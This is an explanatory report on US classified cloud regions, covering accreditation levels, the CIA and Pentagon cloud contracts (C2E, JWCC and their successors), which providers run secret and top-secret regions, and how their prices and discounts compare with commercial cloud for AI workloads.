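# Classified Cloud Regions: What They Cost and Whether They Can Run Frontier AI

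## What makes a cloud region classified?

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over a network. Providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle own the data centres, and customers pay for the processing and storage they use. Each provider groups its data centres into regions, and runs and prices each region as one unit. Most regions are commercial, meaning almost any paying customer can use them over the public internet. The same four companies also sell the US government computing in classified regions, which hold secret or top-secret data and have no connection to the public internet.

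A cloud region becomes classified when government officials approve the building, the staff, the network connections and the system for data at a given classification level. The machines inside can be ordinary. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) expects a secret cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, according to its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Pentagon's rulebook for cloud companies.

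### From commercial to top secret

US officials classify information as secret if its release could seriously damage national security, and as top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Cloud providers run separate government regions for data that is sensitive but unclassified. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls its version GovCloud. Customers must meet eligibility rules and use separate accounts and credentials, but they can reach GovCloud over the internet and may keep export-controlled technical data there. Even at this level, one step above commercial cloud, the products differ slightly from those in AWS's other regions, and the AWS user guide lists the differences for each service.

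A secret region is a bigger step. AWS offers dedicated network lines into its secret cloud, which serves intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, civilian agencies and defence contractors. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that a version for companies' own classified work opened in June 2026. For its top-secret cloud, AWS advertises complete physical and network isolation and round-the-clock support from US citizens with clearances, though few outsiders can inspect it.

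The Defense Department uses its own scale, called impact levels. DISA defines each level by how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss, corruption or unavailability would do. Four levels are in use. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist, and level 3 was merged into level 4, according to *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* by the consultancy Compass IT Compliance. The table gives DISA's rules for the four remaining levels.

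| Level | Information | Who may share the cloud | Provider staff with access | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified | Anyone | No nationality limit | Public internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified | Mainly government bodies and their contractors | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" | The military's unclassified network, private lines or the internet |
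| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified, including unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | As for IL4 | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified up to secret | Federal agencies and contractors working for them, on wholly dedicated infrastructure | US citizens only | SIPRNet, the military's secret network, or other approved circuits |

DISA marked its rules on separating tenants at IL5 as under review, so that row may change.

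The guide has no "IL7", though officials and reporters often use the term to mean top secret. DISA limits the guide to data up to secret and refers readers to the intelligence community for cloud services above that. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA deleted it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). The providers' paperwork is consistent with this. AWS cites IL6 for its secret cloud, but an intelligence directive and a general federal catalogue of security controls for its top-secret cloud. A company that announces "IL7" approval is therefore using shorthand, and readers need to find out which agency approved what.

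### What each approval covers

DISA's guide governs cloud services that hold Defense Department data up to the secret level. Intelligence systems instead fall under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies. Two ODNI directives are relevant here, one covering the computer system and the other the room around it.

The directive for systems is ICD 503, which ODNI reissued in October 2024 as *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*. Under it, each agency names an authorising official, who must be a government employee and who decides whether to accept the risk of running a given system. The official can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions, or refuse. An assessor, who must be a different person, examines the system first. The official must also judge each system on each "security fabric", meaning the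 top-secret, secret and unclassified environments, so approval for the unclassified environment does not extend to the secret one.

ODNI tries to limit the repetition this causes through reciprocity. Agencies should accept one another's assessments as far as practical, without demanding new tests. They should still test any configuration differences in a new environment, and an authorising official can ask for more testing if they think it necessary.

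The directive for buildings is ICD 705, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). It covers sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence restricted to people admitted to a particular compartment. Agencies may process, store, use or discuss SCI only in a SCIF, a space that an accrediting official has approved beforehand. A top-secret region that holds SCI therefore needs two approvals, one for the system and one for the data hall. An agency head can waive the standard construction rules where the mission requires it, and can delegate that power, but not to the official who accredits the space.

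Builders work from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which covers walls, doors, alarms, access control and soundproofing for these facilities, known as SCIFs. The specifications are meant to prevent break-ins, observation from outside and "compromising emanations", stray signals from which an eavesdropper might reconstruct data. The Center advises builders to agree their security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. It also warns that prefabricated structures sold as built to SCIF standards may not pass without changes. A provider that builds an ordinary data hall and seeks accreditation afterwards therefore risks being refused.

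### One system, from request to approval

Suppose an Army logistics office wants to use a commercial provider's data centre to run a tool that searches secret maintenance records. The office first determines that its data belongs at IL6. If it chooses a provider in the Defense Department's cloud catalogue that already holds an IL6 approval, much of the remaining work is already done. If it prefers a new provider without that approval, that work still has to be completed.

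A newcomer first needs a sponsor inside the Defense Department. For unclassified work in a company's own data centre, procurement rules normally require the provider to hold DISA's approval before it wins the contract. DISA says that order is impossible at IL6 for a company without an existing cleared facility. Such a company needs the contract first, because the contract generates a form, the DD-254, that sets out the classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency needs that form to clear the facility, and only then can DISA approve the service. Firms that already have classified contracts and cleared buildings avoid this problem, which gives incumbents a real advantage. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology,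 to speed up clearances for startups.

Besides cleared premises, the company must have cleared staff to manage the service, including its top corporate management, or show that it can get such staff. At least five employees need a Tier 5 background investigation, the level required for a top-secret clearance.

Next, an accredited private assessor tests the service against the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for reviewing cloud security. The Defense Department adds its own controls to that baseline, and a further set for classified systems. DISA and the counterintelligence agency check the assessor's report together. If they are satisfied, DISA grants a provisional authorisation. It applies only to that service, so the provider must repeat the process for its next product.

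The logistics office still can't switch its tool on. Its own authorising official must first review the provider's file and how the office has built and configured the tool, then accept the remaining risk by issuing an authority to operate. AWS says its provisional authorisation is reusable and cuts the time customers need for their own approvals. DISA designed the process for this reuse, letting each customer inherit the controls that the provider already meets. How much a customer inherits depends on what it buys. An office renting bare servers must itself secure the operating system and the application, while one buying finished software has far less to secure.

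A company that sells finished software on someone else's cloud, as an AI developer might, inherits the security of that cloud, but DISA still requires a separate provisional authorisation for the software. Once DISA grants an authorisation, assessors return every year, DISA reviews significant changes, and it can revoke the authorisation if the provider falls out of compliance.

If the records had been top-secret intelligence, an intelligence agency's authorising official would have replaced DISA under ICD 503, and the data hall would have needed accreditation as a SCIF. A copy of the tool already running in a secret region would have needed a new authorisation decision.

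### Isolation in practice

IL5 and IL6 differ more in their physical and personnel requirements than in their technical controls. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, most of the extra Defense Department controls at IL5 also apply at IL6, along with the set for classified systems. DISA likewise describes the IL6 approval process as mirroring the unclassified one except for facility and personnel clearances.

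An IL6 cloud must be a closed environment that contains its own processing, storage and management systems. Engineers at a commercial cloud provider's headquarters can monitor and repair machines in many regions over the company's network, but in a secret region they must work from inside the boundary and log in with a hardware token for the secret network. DISA lets federal agencies share the same machines with only software separating them, but it bars everyone else, so the provider can't rent idle classified servers to commercial customers.

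Everyone with access to the systems must be a US citizen and have undergone at least the background investigation required for a secret clearance. Administrators whose mistakes could have government-wide effects need the deeper Tier 5 investigation or must work under a supervisor who has had one. Cleaners also need either an investigation or an escort.

A sealed region still needs software updates, and its users sometimes need to send results out. Both usually pass through a cross-domain solution, which is a controlled gateway between networks at different classification levels, or travel on physical media that staff inspect. When files move up, from unclassified to secret, the main danger is malicious code, so staff scan them and confirm where they came from before installing them. When files move down, the danger is a leak. DISA calls it a "data spill" when classified information ends up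 on a system not approved to hold it, and spills must be reported immediately. Downward transfers therefore require a check of the content itself, which is slower and harder to automate than the upward checks.

This boundary affects serving, fine-tuning and pretraining differently. Serving means running a finished model to answer requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised body of data. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and uses a very large body of data. To serve a commercial model in a secret region, staff move its weights (the numbers that make up the model) up through the gateway, and users' questions and the model's answers then stay inside. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, so an agency that fine-tunes one on secret records would most likely have to treat the new weights as secret and keep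 them in the region.

### Three meanings of "premium"

"Classified cloud costs more" can mean any of three things. The narrowest is the price premium, the percentage by which a provider's listed rate in a classified or government region exceeds its commercial rate for the same service. It is the easiest to state, but only where the provider publishes both rates.

Total cost also includes support plans, approval work, cleared staff on the customer's side, and capacity that the customer reserves but leaves idle. Some of these costs apply well below the classified levels. Google Cloud, for example, requires customers who rely on its IL2, IL4 or IL5 authorisations to use its Assured Workloads controls and one of two higher support plans. Hourly chip rates do not include the cost of that support.

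Waiting for new chips also costs money. If a new chip reaches commercial regions first, classified users keep paying for older ones that do less work per hour.

These costs multiply. For a customer that reserves chips around the clock, the cost of a unit of useful work is roughly:

price per GPU-hour ÷ (utilisation × work done per busy hour)

In a hypothetical example, a commercial customer pays $4 per GPU-hour and keeps its chips busy 80% of the time. Its new chips do two units of work per busy hour, so each unit costs $2.50. An agency pays $5 per GPU-hour and keeps its chips busy 40% of the time. Its chips are the previous model and do one unit per busy hour, so each unit costs $12.50. The agency's listed price is only 25% higher, but it pays five times as much for the same work, because the lower utilisation doubles the cost per unit and the older chips double it again.

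Even this understates what an agency loses by waiting when it lacks a service rather than a faster chip. If a model isn't available at the secret level, there is no classified price to compare, and the agency loses whatever it could have done with the model in the meantime.

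## Who sells secret and top-secret cloud, and under which contracts?

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are suppliers on both of the main US contracts for classified cloud. Intelligence agencies buy through Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), which the CIA runs, and the Defense Department buys through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Both contracts set the terms and the list of suppliers in advance. An agency commits money only when it places a task order, which is a specific purchase under those terms. The large sums that press reports give for these contracts are ceilings or forecasts, and the Pentagon's orders are well below them.

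### From one supplier to several

The CIA started this market in 2013, when it awarded Amazon a contract called C2S to supply cloud computing to the intelligence agencies. Konkel puts the contract's value at $600 million. It ran to 2023, so if that figure covers the whole term, the average was about $60 million a year.

C2S gave Amazon a long head start. In November 2020, Amazon was still the only company approved to host data at every level up to top secret, and Microsoft was one level below, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract*. That month the CIA awarded the successor contract, C2E, to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. The five compete for task orders at levels up to top secret.

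Much less is known about C2E's size. Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020) traces the usual figure of "tens of billions" of dollars to procurement documents that the CIA issued in 2019, before it had chosen any supplier. The CIA declined to give a value at the award and did not release the contract. The 15-year term also appears in an early document, a February 2020 draft that proposed a five-year base period and two five-year options, according to C4ISRNET's *CIA awards intel community's cloud contract to several vendors* (2020).

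If the final contract kept those terms, the base period ended in late 2025. In June 2026 Amazon announced credits for intelligence agencies. The credits rely on its C2E contract and run through October 2030. That end date would fit a first option lasting until late 2030, but it doesn't prove that the CIA has exercised the option. Amazon has a separate multibillion-dollar contract with the National Security Agency, known as Wild and Stormy, so C2E doesn't cover all intelligence spending on cloud.

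The Pentagon took longer to reach the same model. Its earlier contract, JEDI, was meant for a single company, and Amazon sued when the department chose Microsoft. The department dropped JEDI in July 2021 and announced JWCC in its place. In December 2022 it awarded JWCC to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, for work at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022) quotes the department's chief information officer as saying that none of the department's other clouds covered all three levels across the whole department. The contract also let military offices deal directly with the cloud companies, without a reseller.

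JWCC has a ceiling of $9 billion. All four companies share it, according to DISA's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021). Amazon's copy of the contract lists the full $9 billion as the total award, which could be misread as a separate $9 billion for each company. The contract has a three-year base period and two one-year options, and the second option would run from 8 December 2026 to 7 December 2027.

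### How a task order gets its price

Suppose the Army logistics office from the previous section wants to buy computing for its secret search tool through JWCC. It writes down what it needs, and either DISA or another Defense Department contracting office places the order. Normally all four companies can compete for the order, which is called a "fair opportunity", but procurement rules allow exceptions, for instance when only one company can do the work. The process takes 45 business days on average from request to award, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026), a report on DISA officials' talks at a military technology conference.

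The companies set part of the price before they compete for an order. Each keeps a JWCC catalogue of services and unit prices, and a service normally needs government authorisation before it can be listed. Under Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), the contract that Amazon signed, JWCC prices generally must not exceed the company's commercial catalogue prices. A company can then discount its JWCC prices further or offer credits to win a particular order.

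The contract has separate order lines for unclassified, secret and top-secret cloud, and for support at each level. The logistics office would use the secret lines. It would pay monthly for what it used, at the discounted rate in its order or the current JWCC rate, whichever was lower. Each order line has a spending cap. The company must warn the contracting officer when usage reaches 75% of the cap, and must stop service before usage exceeds it. If an AI tool became popular faster than the office expected, it could go offline until someone added money.

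If a contracting office outside DISA places the order, it must add a 1% fee for DISA.

The Pentagon described these terms at the award as "commercial pricing, or better", but the contract leaves room for a price premium in classified regions. A company can request an exception for a service that fails the normal catalogue tests, one of which is price, if it submits pricing data and the contracting officer approves. The contract's price attachment is also titled "JWCC Catalog, Discounts, Premiums, and Fees", so the parties evidently allowed for premiums of some kind. How good the terms are also depends on which commercial price is the benchmark. A secret service priced no higher than its equivalent in a commercial region is a much better deal than one priced no higher than a separate list for government customers.

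Another clause, which bars reserved capacity from JWCC catalogues, could matter more for AI. Commercial customers often get lower prices by reserving computing capacity for a year or more, but the government refuses any commitment that might outlast a task order. The contract lets officials consider reservations on individual orders once they have controls to keep those reservations within fiscal and contract law. An agency that wants thousands of chips for several years would have to negotiate an arrangement outside the catalogue.

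The JWCC contract also requires a provider to get official approval before it lets anyone outside the Defense Department use classified JWCC infrastructure or moves that infrastructure to a different classification level. So capacity that a provider installs for military customers isn't automatically available to an intelligence agency outside the department.

### How much the Pentagon has ordered

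The published totals for JWCC conflict, partly because they measure different things.

In 2025 George Lamb, the Pentagon's director of cloud and software modernisation, said that task orders had reached $2.7 billion. MeriTalk (2025) quotes him as saying that about 50% was for unclassified work, about 30% for classified and "the remaining 10 percent" for top-secret operations. Those shares add up to only 90%. "Classified" here presumably means secret, since top-secret work is listed separately.

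The missing tenth is worth $270 million. Secret and top-secret orders together came to about $1.1 billion if it belongs to unclassified work, or about $1.35 billion if it belongs to either classified category. Top-secret orders alone were worth between $270 million and $540 million. At the hypothetical $5 per GPU-hour used earlier, $270 million would rent about 6,200 AI chips for one year, but the actual orders also had to cover ordinary servers, storage and support.

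The 2026 figures come from the conference that AFCEA covered, where DISA's JWCC programme manager, Alee Long, reported more than 200 task orders. AFCEA gives their life-cycle value as "just over $7 million", but Long probably said, or meant, $7 billion. The lower figure would average about $35,000 an order and is far below every other published total.

The most recent figure is much lower. In September 2026, Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) used data from GovTribe, a company that tracks government contracts, to report that the department had obligated $1 billion under JWCC. Amazon had $564 million of this (55%) and Microsoft had $291 million (28%). Google and Oracle shared the other 17%, roughly $175 million.

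These totals could all be roughly right. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, while a life-cycle value probably counts the most an order could be worth over its full term. A five-year order worth up to $50 million, funded one year at a time, might add $50 million to the life-cycle total but only $10 million to obligations in its first year. GovTribe's data may also miss some classified orders. The best recent figure for money committed is $1 billion, about 11% of the ceiling after almost four years.

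There is no comparable 2026 split by classification level. Long said most of the workload was at IL5 and IL6, which is compatible with Lamb's account because IL5 is unclassified.

None of these totals isolates spending on classified regions. JWCC orders can include training, help desks, travel and portable computing devices for troops in the field. The totals also leave out cloud services that the department buys elsewhere. "I know there's a lot more out there," Lamb said. As of 2025, JWCC was mandatory only for top-secret work. Other cloud deals had to include a path to JWCC, but the Air Force, for example, could keep its own platform, Cloud One.

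More of that spending is moving onto the contract. In June 2026 the Navy's Neptune Cloud Management Office announced one JWCC task order with each of the four companies. The orders pool Navy and Marine Corps cloud purchases to qualify for volume discounts. The office gave no dollar values.

### What will replace JWCC

The Pentagon's planned successor was called JWCC Next until May 2026. DISA's *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026) renamed it the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace and divided it into three contracts. DISA has since reduced these to two, Core and Premier.

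Core is the direct replacement for JWCC. In early September 2026, DISA asked for bids, due by 6 October. The contract could last ten years, in two five-year periods, and has a ceiling of $21.6 billion. That is more than double JWCC's ceiling, but the contract could run twice as long, so the average ceiling per year rises only from $1.8 billion to about $2.2 billion. DISA does not appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026.

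According to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026), Core covers data from public to top-secret intelligence and is open to US-based "hyperscale" providers, meaning those with very large global cloud businesses. The four current suppliers are the obvious candidates, but AFCEA's report also mentioned IBM as a possible participant. DISA intends Core to serve customers across the federal government, while JWCC is for the Defense Department.

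Premier would bring in smaller cloud companies and software firms. MeriTalk describes two tiers, one for providers that already hold a provisional authorisation and one for newer companies still seeking it. The newer companies could start joining the marketplace and let agencies evaluate their products while the approval process continues. That could reduce the incumbents' advantage at IL6. Newcomers could move into broader operational use only after authorisation, so they could not handle secret data before then.

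DISA is also considering whether to admit companies that have FedRAMP or intelligence community approvals but no Defense Department authorisation. Officials had hoped to award Core and Premier at about the same time. DISA now expects to publish the final Premier solicitation in early 2027 and award contracts in the third quarter that year.

### What each provider runs

A company can win a place on a contract before it has a working classified region. When the CIA awarded C2E in 2020, four of the five winners could not yet host top-secret data. JWCC had a similar delay. Long said the companies had worked to provide environments at higher security levels over time, and that the contract now offers services up to top secret.

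Amazon has the longest record. It opened its first top-secret region in 2014, its first secret region, Secret-East, in 2017, and a second top-secret region in 2021. On 22 October 2025 it opened a second secret region, Secret-West. AWS (2025) lists approvals there under IL6 and ICD 503, so military and intelligence customers can both use it. Secret-West has several availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres designed so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others. With two secret regions, customers can keep a working copy of a secret system in another part of the country.

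Microsoft also runs its own classified regions. DISA approved Microsoft's secret cloud, Azure Government Secret, at IL6 in December 2019. Azure Government Top Secret became generally available in August 2021, nine months after the C2E award. The secret cloud began with two regions, but the number of top-secret regions is unclear.

Google delivers classified cloud mostly through Google Distributed Cloud, a set of servers and software that a customer can install in its own data centre or a contractor's, with no connection to Google's network or the internet. Google announced in April 2024 that officials had approved the product for secret and top-secret intelligence work and for top-secret defence work. The product received IL6 approval in 2025. The number of regions is a poor measure of Google's capacity, because each installation can be built for a particular customer. An agency may need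 to install more hardware to expand, whereas a customer of a large shared region could use any spare machines there.

Oracle builds isolated regions for classified customers and markets them as national security regions. The number of these regions and their approval dates are less certain than for its rivals' regions. Oracle can compete for classified orders under C2E and JWCC, but its place on those contracts doesn't establish how much computing capacity it has ready at each classification level.

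| Provider | Secret | Top secret | Known regions | Form of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Since 2017; second region October 2025 | Since 2014; second region 2021 | Two secret, at least two top secret | Regions that Amazon runs for many agencies |
| Microsoft | IL6 approval December 2019 | Generally available August 2021 | At least two secret; top-secret number unclear | Regions that Microsoft runs for many agencies |
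| Google | Intelligence approval April 2024; IL6 2025 | Approval April 2024 | Not a useful count | Isolated systems in a customer's or contractor's data centre |
| Oracle | Marketed; approval date uncertain | Marketed; approval date uncertain | Unclear | Isolated regions |

The table shows when each company could first take on classified work, but not how many AI chips each region holds. A region with a few hundred older chips would look the same as one with tens of thousands of new ones. Amazon has promised to spend up to $50 billion on AI capacity for government, but that is for planned expansion and doesn't show how many machines are already in place.

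### New buyers and sellers in 2026

Three announcements in the summer of 2026 widened the market beyond the usual agencies and suppliers. Two concern systems already in operation, and the third concerns one that is still planned.

The first was AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, a version of Amazon's secret cloud that opened in June 2026 to cleared contractors and research institutions. It is meant for the classified work that defence contractors do on systems they own, such as the computers they use to design a weapon. Contractors do a lot of this work, and have generally had to build and maintain the systems on their own premises. Konkel reports that the service has an IL6 authorisation and fits the compliance process that contractors already follow with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

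Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to put classified work on the service. Amazon says the service cuts the time needed to set up a secret computing environment from months to days, but that doesn't include the time to get the clearances that a company and its staff need beforehand. The service only handles work up to the secret level, so contractors need a different service for top-secret work.

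Later that month the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for "Secret/Restricted Data". Restricted Data is a legal category for information about nuclear weapons and related materials. It has its own access rules, so an ordinary secret approval isn't enough. NNSA built the system with Amazon and calls it the first cloud with an agency-wide authorisation for such data (NNSA, 2026). It connects the laboratories that design weapons with the plants that produce them, so staff can share engineering and simulation tools.

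NNSA says this cloud already supports product development, simulation and data analysis, and will have a role in the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in science. But NNSA hasn't shown that the cloud is doing large-scale AI work. The announcement doesn't give a price or chip count, or identify a contract.

On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading AI laboratories, and Leidos, a large government contractor, announced that they would put CoreWeave's cloud platform inside SCIFs for defence and intelligence customers. CoreWeave would supply the AI platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design, cyber operations and the connection to agencies' own systems (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

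This arrangement could shorten CoreWeave's path into the market, since it wouldn't have to build all of that expertise itself. But a SCIF accreditation covers only the room, so CoreWeave's system would still need its own approval. CoreWeave may also need a different contract than the large cloud companies use. DISA reserved Core for hyperscale providers, and Premier is the part of the new marketplace for smaller infrastructure companies. DISA doesn't expect to award Premier until the third quarter of 2027, so until then CoreWeave would probably have to sell through Leidos or under a separate agreement with an agency.

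## How much more does a classified region charge?

The companies that run classified regions don't publish separate rates for them, so nobody outside the government and its suppliers can check the price premium. The closest listed figure is for GovCloud, Amazon's unclassified government region, where an average server costs 17.8% more than in Amazon's cheapest region. List prices in classified regions are probably higher still. An agency's bill also depends on its discounts and how it sets up its systems, either of which can affect the total more than the premium does.

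### Prices behind a login

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, looked for classified rates in 2018 and couldn't find them. *Comparing Cloud Costs Equitably* (Buck, Dubelko and colleagues, 2018) priced sample applications at several impact levels across six cloud services. The IL6 sample had four servers running around the clock and 6,000 gigabytes of storage. Only Amazon's service, of the six, was approved to host it, and the paper left the price blank because Amazon did not publish the rates for its secret region.

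They did price similar applications at the levels below, at $1,100 to $3,200 a month for IL4 and $2,000 to $4,400 for IL5. IL5 regions may charge a premium, but it can't be measured from these ranges because the IL5 application also had 40,000 gigabytes of archived records and a fully running backup.

No hourly rate for a secret or top-secret region appears to be public in federal price schedules or military rate cards. An early AWS notice about its secret region told customers to get the list of services from their account executive. When Amazon introduced a new discount for the secret region in July 2025, it gave a maximum percentage but no rates, and asked customers to get in touch. Microsoft's monthly JWCC catalogue includes its secret and top-secret regions, but only people with a military access card can open its JWCC price calculator.

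Public records of individual purchases don't help much. HigherGov's *HC105023D0005-W519TC25FA004*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, describes a fixed-price Army order under JWCC for Amazon computing and storage. The order covers IL4, IL5 and IL6 together, so even with the total and the number of servers, an outsider couldn't separate the secret (IL6) rate from the unclassified ones.

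Classification may not be the main reason these prices aren't public. Under the JWCC contract that Washington Headquarters Services released, a company can't use its licence terms to declare its price list confidential. The Freedom of Information Act determines what the government must disclose. But the Act has an exemption for commercial information, which officials used to black out some amounts in the released copy. The unit prices for cloud services are in a separate catalogue.

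### Oracle's claim of equal prices

In an undated post aimed at intelligence agencies, Oracle says it charges the same in its classified regions as in its commercial cloud. If this is true, anyone can find the list price of an Oracle server in a secret region by looking up the commercial price in Oracle's public cost estimator.

Oracle adds that its competitors charge more for unclassified government regions, and even more for classified ones, "for the same cloud infrastructure". The post is a sales pitch by a former FBI official who had joined Oracle about 18 months earlier, and it includes no figures for competitors' mark-ups. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not appear to have replied publicly, and there seems to be no independent comparison of classified prices.

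MITRE's work gives some support to the claim about competitors. Buck and colleagues found that providers often charged more at higher impact levels, and that some added a charge between IL4 and IL5. They recorded different prices by impact level at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But they had no IL6 prices and did not study Oracle, so they could not confirm the second mark-up, from unclassified to classified, or Oracle's equal pricing.

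The JWCC contract doesn't settle how much more a classified region charges, because its price attachment allows for premiums. Any premium or discount in that attachment also applies to services the company adds later, unless the two sides negotiate something else. A mark-up on secret servers agreed in 2022 could therefore apply to an AI server added in 2026. If a price falls in the commercial catalogue, the JWCC catalogue must also change.

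Charging the same price in every region wouldn't by itself make Oracle the cheapest supplier. Suppose Oracle charged $1.00 an hour for a server everywhere, while a competitor charged $0.80 in its commercial region and $0.96 in its secret one. The competitor would charge a 20% premium for the secret region and still cost less. Oracle also claims that its cloud infrastructure costs between a quarter and a half of what competitors charge, but the post offers no price comparison to support this. An agency choosing a supplier needs to compare the suppliers' classified prices. The premium matters more when the agency is deciding whether a piece of work has to be in a classified region at all.

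### What the listed prices show

CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)*, a page on a price-tracking website, lists an average price of $0.2841 an hour for a basket of common servers in Amazon's eastern government region. That is 17.8% more than the average of about $0.241 in Amazon's cheapest region. At these prices, running one server for a year would cost about $2,490 in GovCloud, roughly $376 more than in the cheapest region. The page is undated, so its prices may be out of date.

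GovCloud costs 17.8% more than Amazon's cheapest region, so the gap would be smaller for a company whose nearest commercial region costs more. Nine of Amazon's 36 regions cost more than GovCloud, so the price difference between Amazon's cheapest and most expensive regions is larger than the GovCloud premium.

The average mark-up on ordinary servers is a weak guide to AI servers. GovCloud offers only 561 (38%) of Amazon's 1,469 server types, so the rest have no government price to compare. If the average mark-up of about 18% applied to AI chips, a hypothetical commercial price of $4 per GPU-hour would rise to $4.71. For 1,000 chips running all year, that would add about $6.2 million to a commercial bill of $35 million. The real mark-up on AI servers could be higher or lower, since a provider with few AI chips in a government region need not apply its usual one.

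A classified region also has costs that GovCloud avoids, such as a closed network and fully cleared staff, so its list prices are likely to be higher. But agencies and companies rarely pay list prices, and the premium that matters is the one left after discounts on both sides:

net premium = (1 + listed premium) × (1 − government discount) ÷ (1 − commercial discount) − 1

The Army's cloud-buying programme, Cloud Account Management Optimization (CAMO), has advertised discounts of 15% to 38% on unclassified cloud services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force's $1.4B 'Cloud One' Contract*. The table applies those two percentages to the 17.8% listed premium. The combinations are illustrations, not observed prices.

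| Government customer's discount | Commercial customer's discount | Net premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18% |
| 15% | None | 0% |
| 38% | None | −27% |
| 38% | 38% | 18% |
| None | 38% | 90% |

If only the commercial customer gets a discount, the government could pay almost twice as much as that customer. If only the government gets one, a discount of about 15% is enough to cancel the listed premium. So a classified customer could pay less than 17.8% above the commercial price, even if every classified list price is higher than GovCloud's.

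### Why configuration can matter more

MITRE also showed how much a cloud bill can vary within a single region. Buck and colleagues started with a real application on Amazon's cloud, which used 13 small servers and about 700 gigabytes of storage. They entered the same basic requirements into Amazon's public calculator several times, changing a few options each time. These are the results, at August 2018 prices:

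| Version | Monthly cost | Difference from actual bill |
|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate, reserved servers | $536 | −51% |
| Basic estimate, pay as you go | $649 | −40% |
| All services, reserved servers | $951 | −12% |
| Actual bill, pay as you go | $1,083 | 0% |
| All services, spread across data centres, with faster database storage | $2,232 | +106% |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest. Most of the increase in the highest figure comes from database storage, which cost $139 a month in the actual bill and $1,127 in the faster version. GovCloud's 17.8% premium would add about $193 a month to the actual bill, while the faster storage adds about five times as much.

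The low estimates are low partly because they leave out equipment that spreads requests across servers ($138), fast temporary storage ($91), technical support ($100) and data transfer ($26), all of which the application was using. Someone who compared a basic commercial estimate with a complete quote for a secret region would therefore mistake the cost of these missing items for a large "classified premium".

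The most expensive version is a better product, with faster storage and more protection against failures, and some classified systems need that protection. Buck and colleagues warned that keeping a fully running backup in another region could double the cost. Keeping such a backup in Amazon's second secret region would probably add far more than 17.8% to an agency's costs.

MITRE's application was tiny by AI standards, so its dollar amounts aren't a guide to what an AI service would cost. Chips would probably make up most of an AI service's bill, which would depend less on storage and more on how many chips the agency keeps ready for busy periods.

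### Discounts for commitment

Amazon's largest advertised discount in its secret region is through Savings Plans, which it introduced there in July 2025. They save customers up to 79% on basic rented servers, according to AWS (2025). Customers commit to a steady amount of computing for one or three years, and pay a lower rate for usage up to that amount and the normal rate for anything above it.

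The 79% discount is a maximum, and it applies to an unpublished price. If the normal secret rate were twice the commercial list price, a customer with the full discount would pay 42% of the commercial list price, while a customer who got only 20% off AI servers would pay 160%. The announcement doesn't show which server types qualify for the full discount.

A discount on servers also lowers the total bill by a smaller percentage. In MITRE's example, reserving the servers cut server charges by 24% but the total by only 12%, because storage, support and other services cost the same as before. The total would fall by a larger percentage for an AI service that spent most of its money on chips.

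A commitment can waste money when demand is uneven, because the customer pays for the agreed amount whether or not it uses it. A 24% discount therefore saves money only if the customer uses more than 76% of what it commits to. With a 79% discount, the threshold falls to 21%. The hypothetical agency in the first section kept its chips busy 40% of the time. If it could switch off idle chips and stop paying for them, a commitment would save money only with a discount of more than 60%.

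Many Pentagon customers may be unable to get this discount, because JWCC's restrictions on reserved capacity also cover "committed use", which seems to describe a Savings Plan. Intelligence agencies buy under a different contract, and its terms on commitments are not public.

This restriction could matter more than the listed premium. If a commercial customer got MITRE's 24% saving for reserving servers and an agency couldn't, the agency would pay 31% more even at identical list prices. With GovCloud's 17.8% premium added, it would pay 54% more. In return, the agency could stop at any time without a penalty, which is useful because Congress sets budgets year by year.

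### Credits for moving in

Amazon also offers credits, which reduce a customer's bill without changing the listed price. In June 2026 it offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work from their own computers to its cloud. That is at most about $230 million a year for all the agencies together, if spread evenly. Amazon offered customers in the defence sector up to $20 million over three years, or less than $7 million a year.

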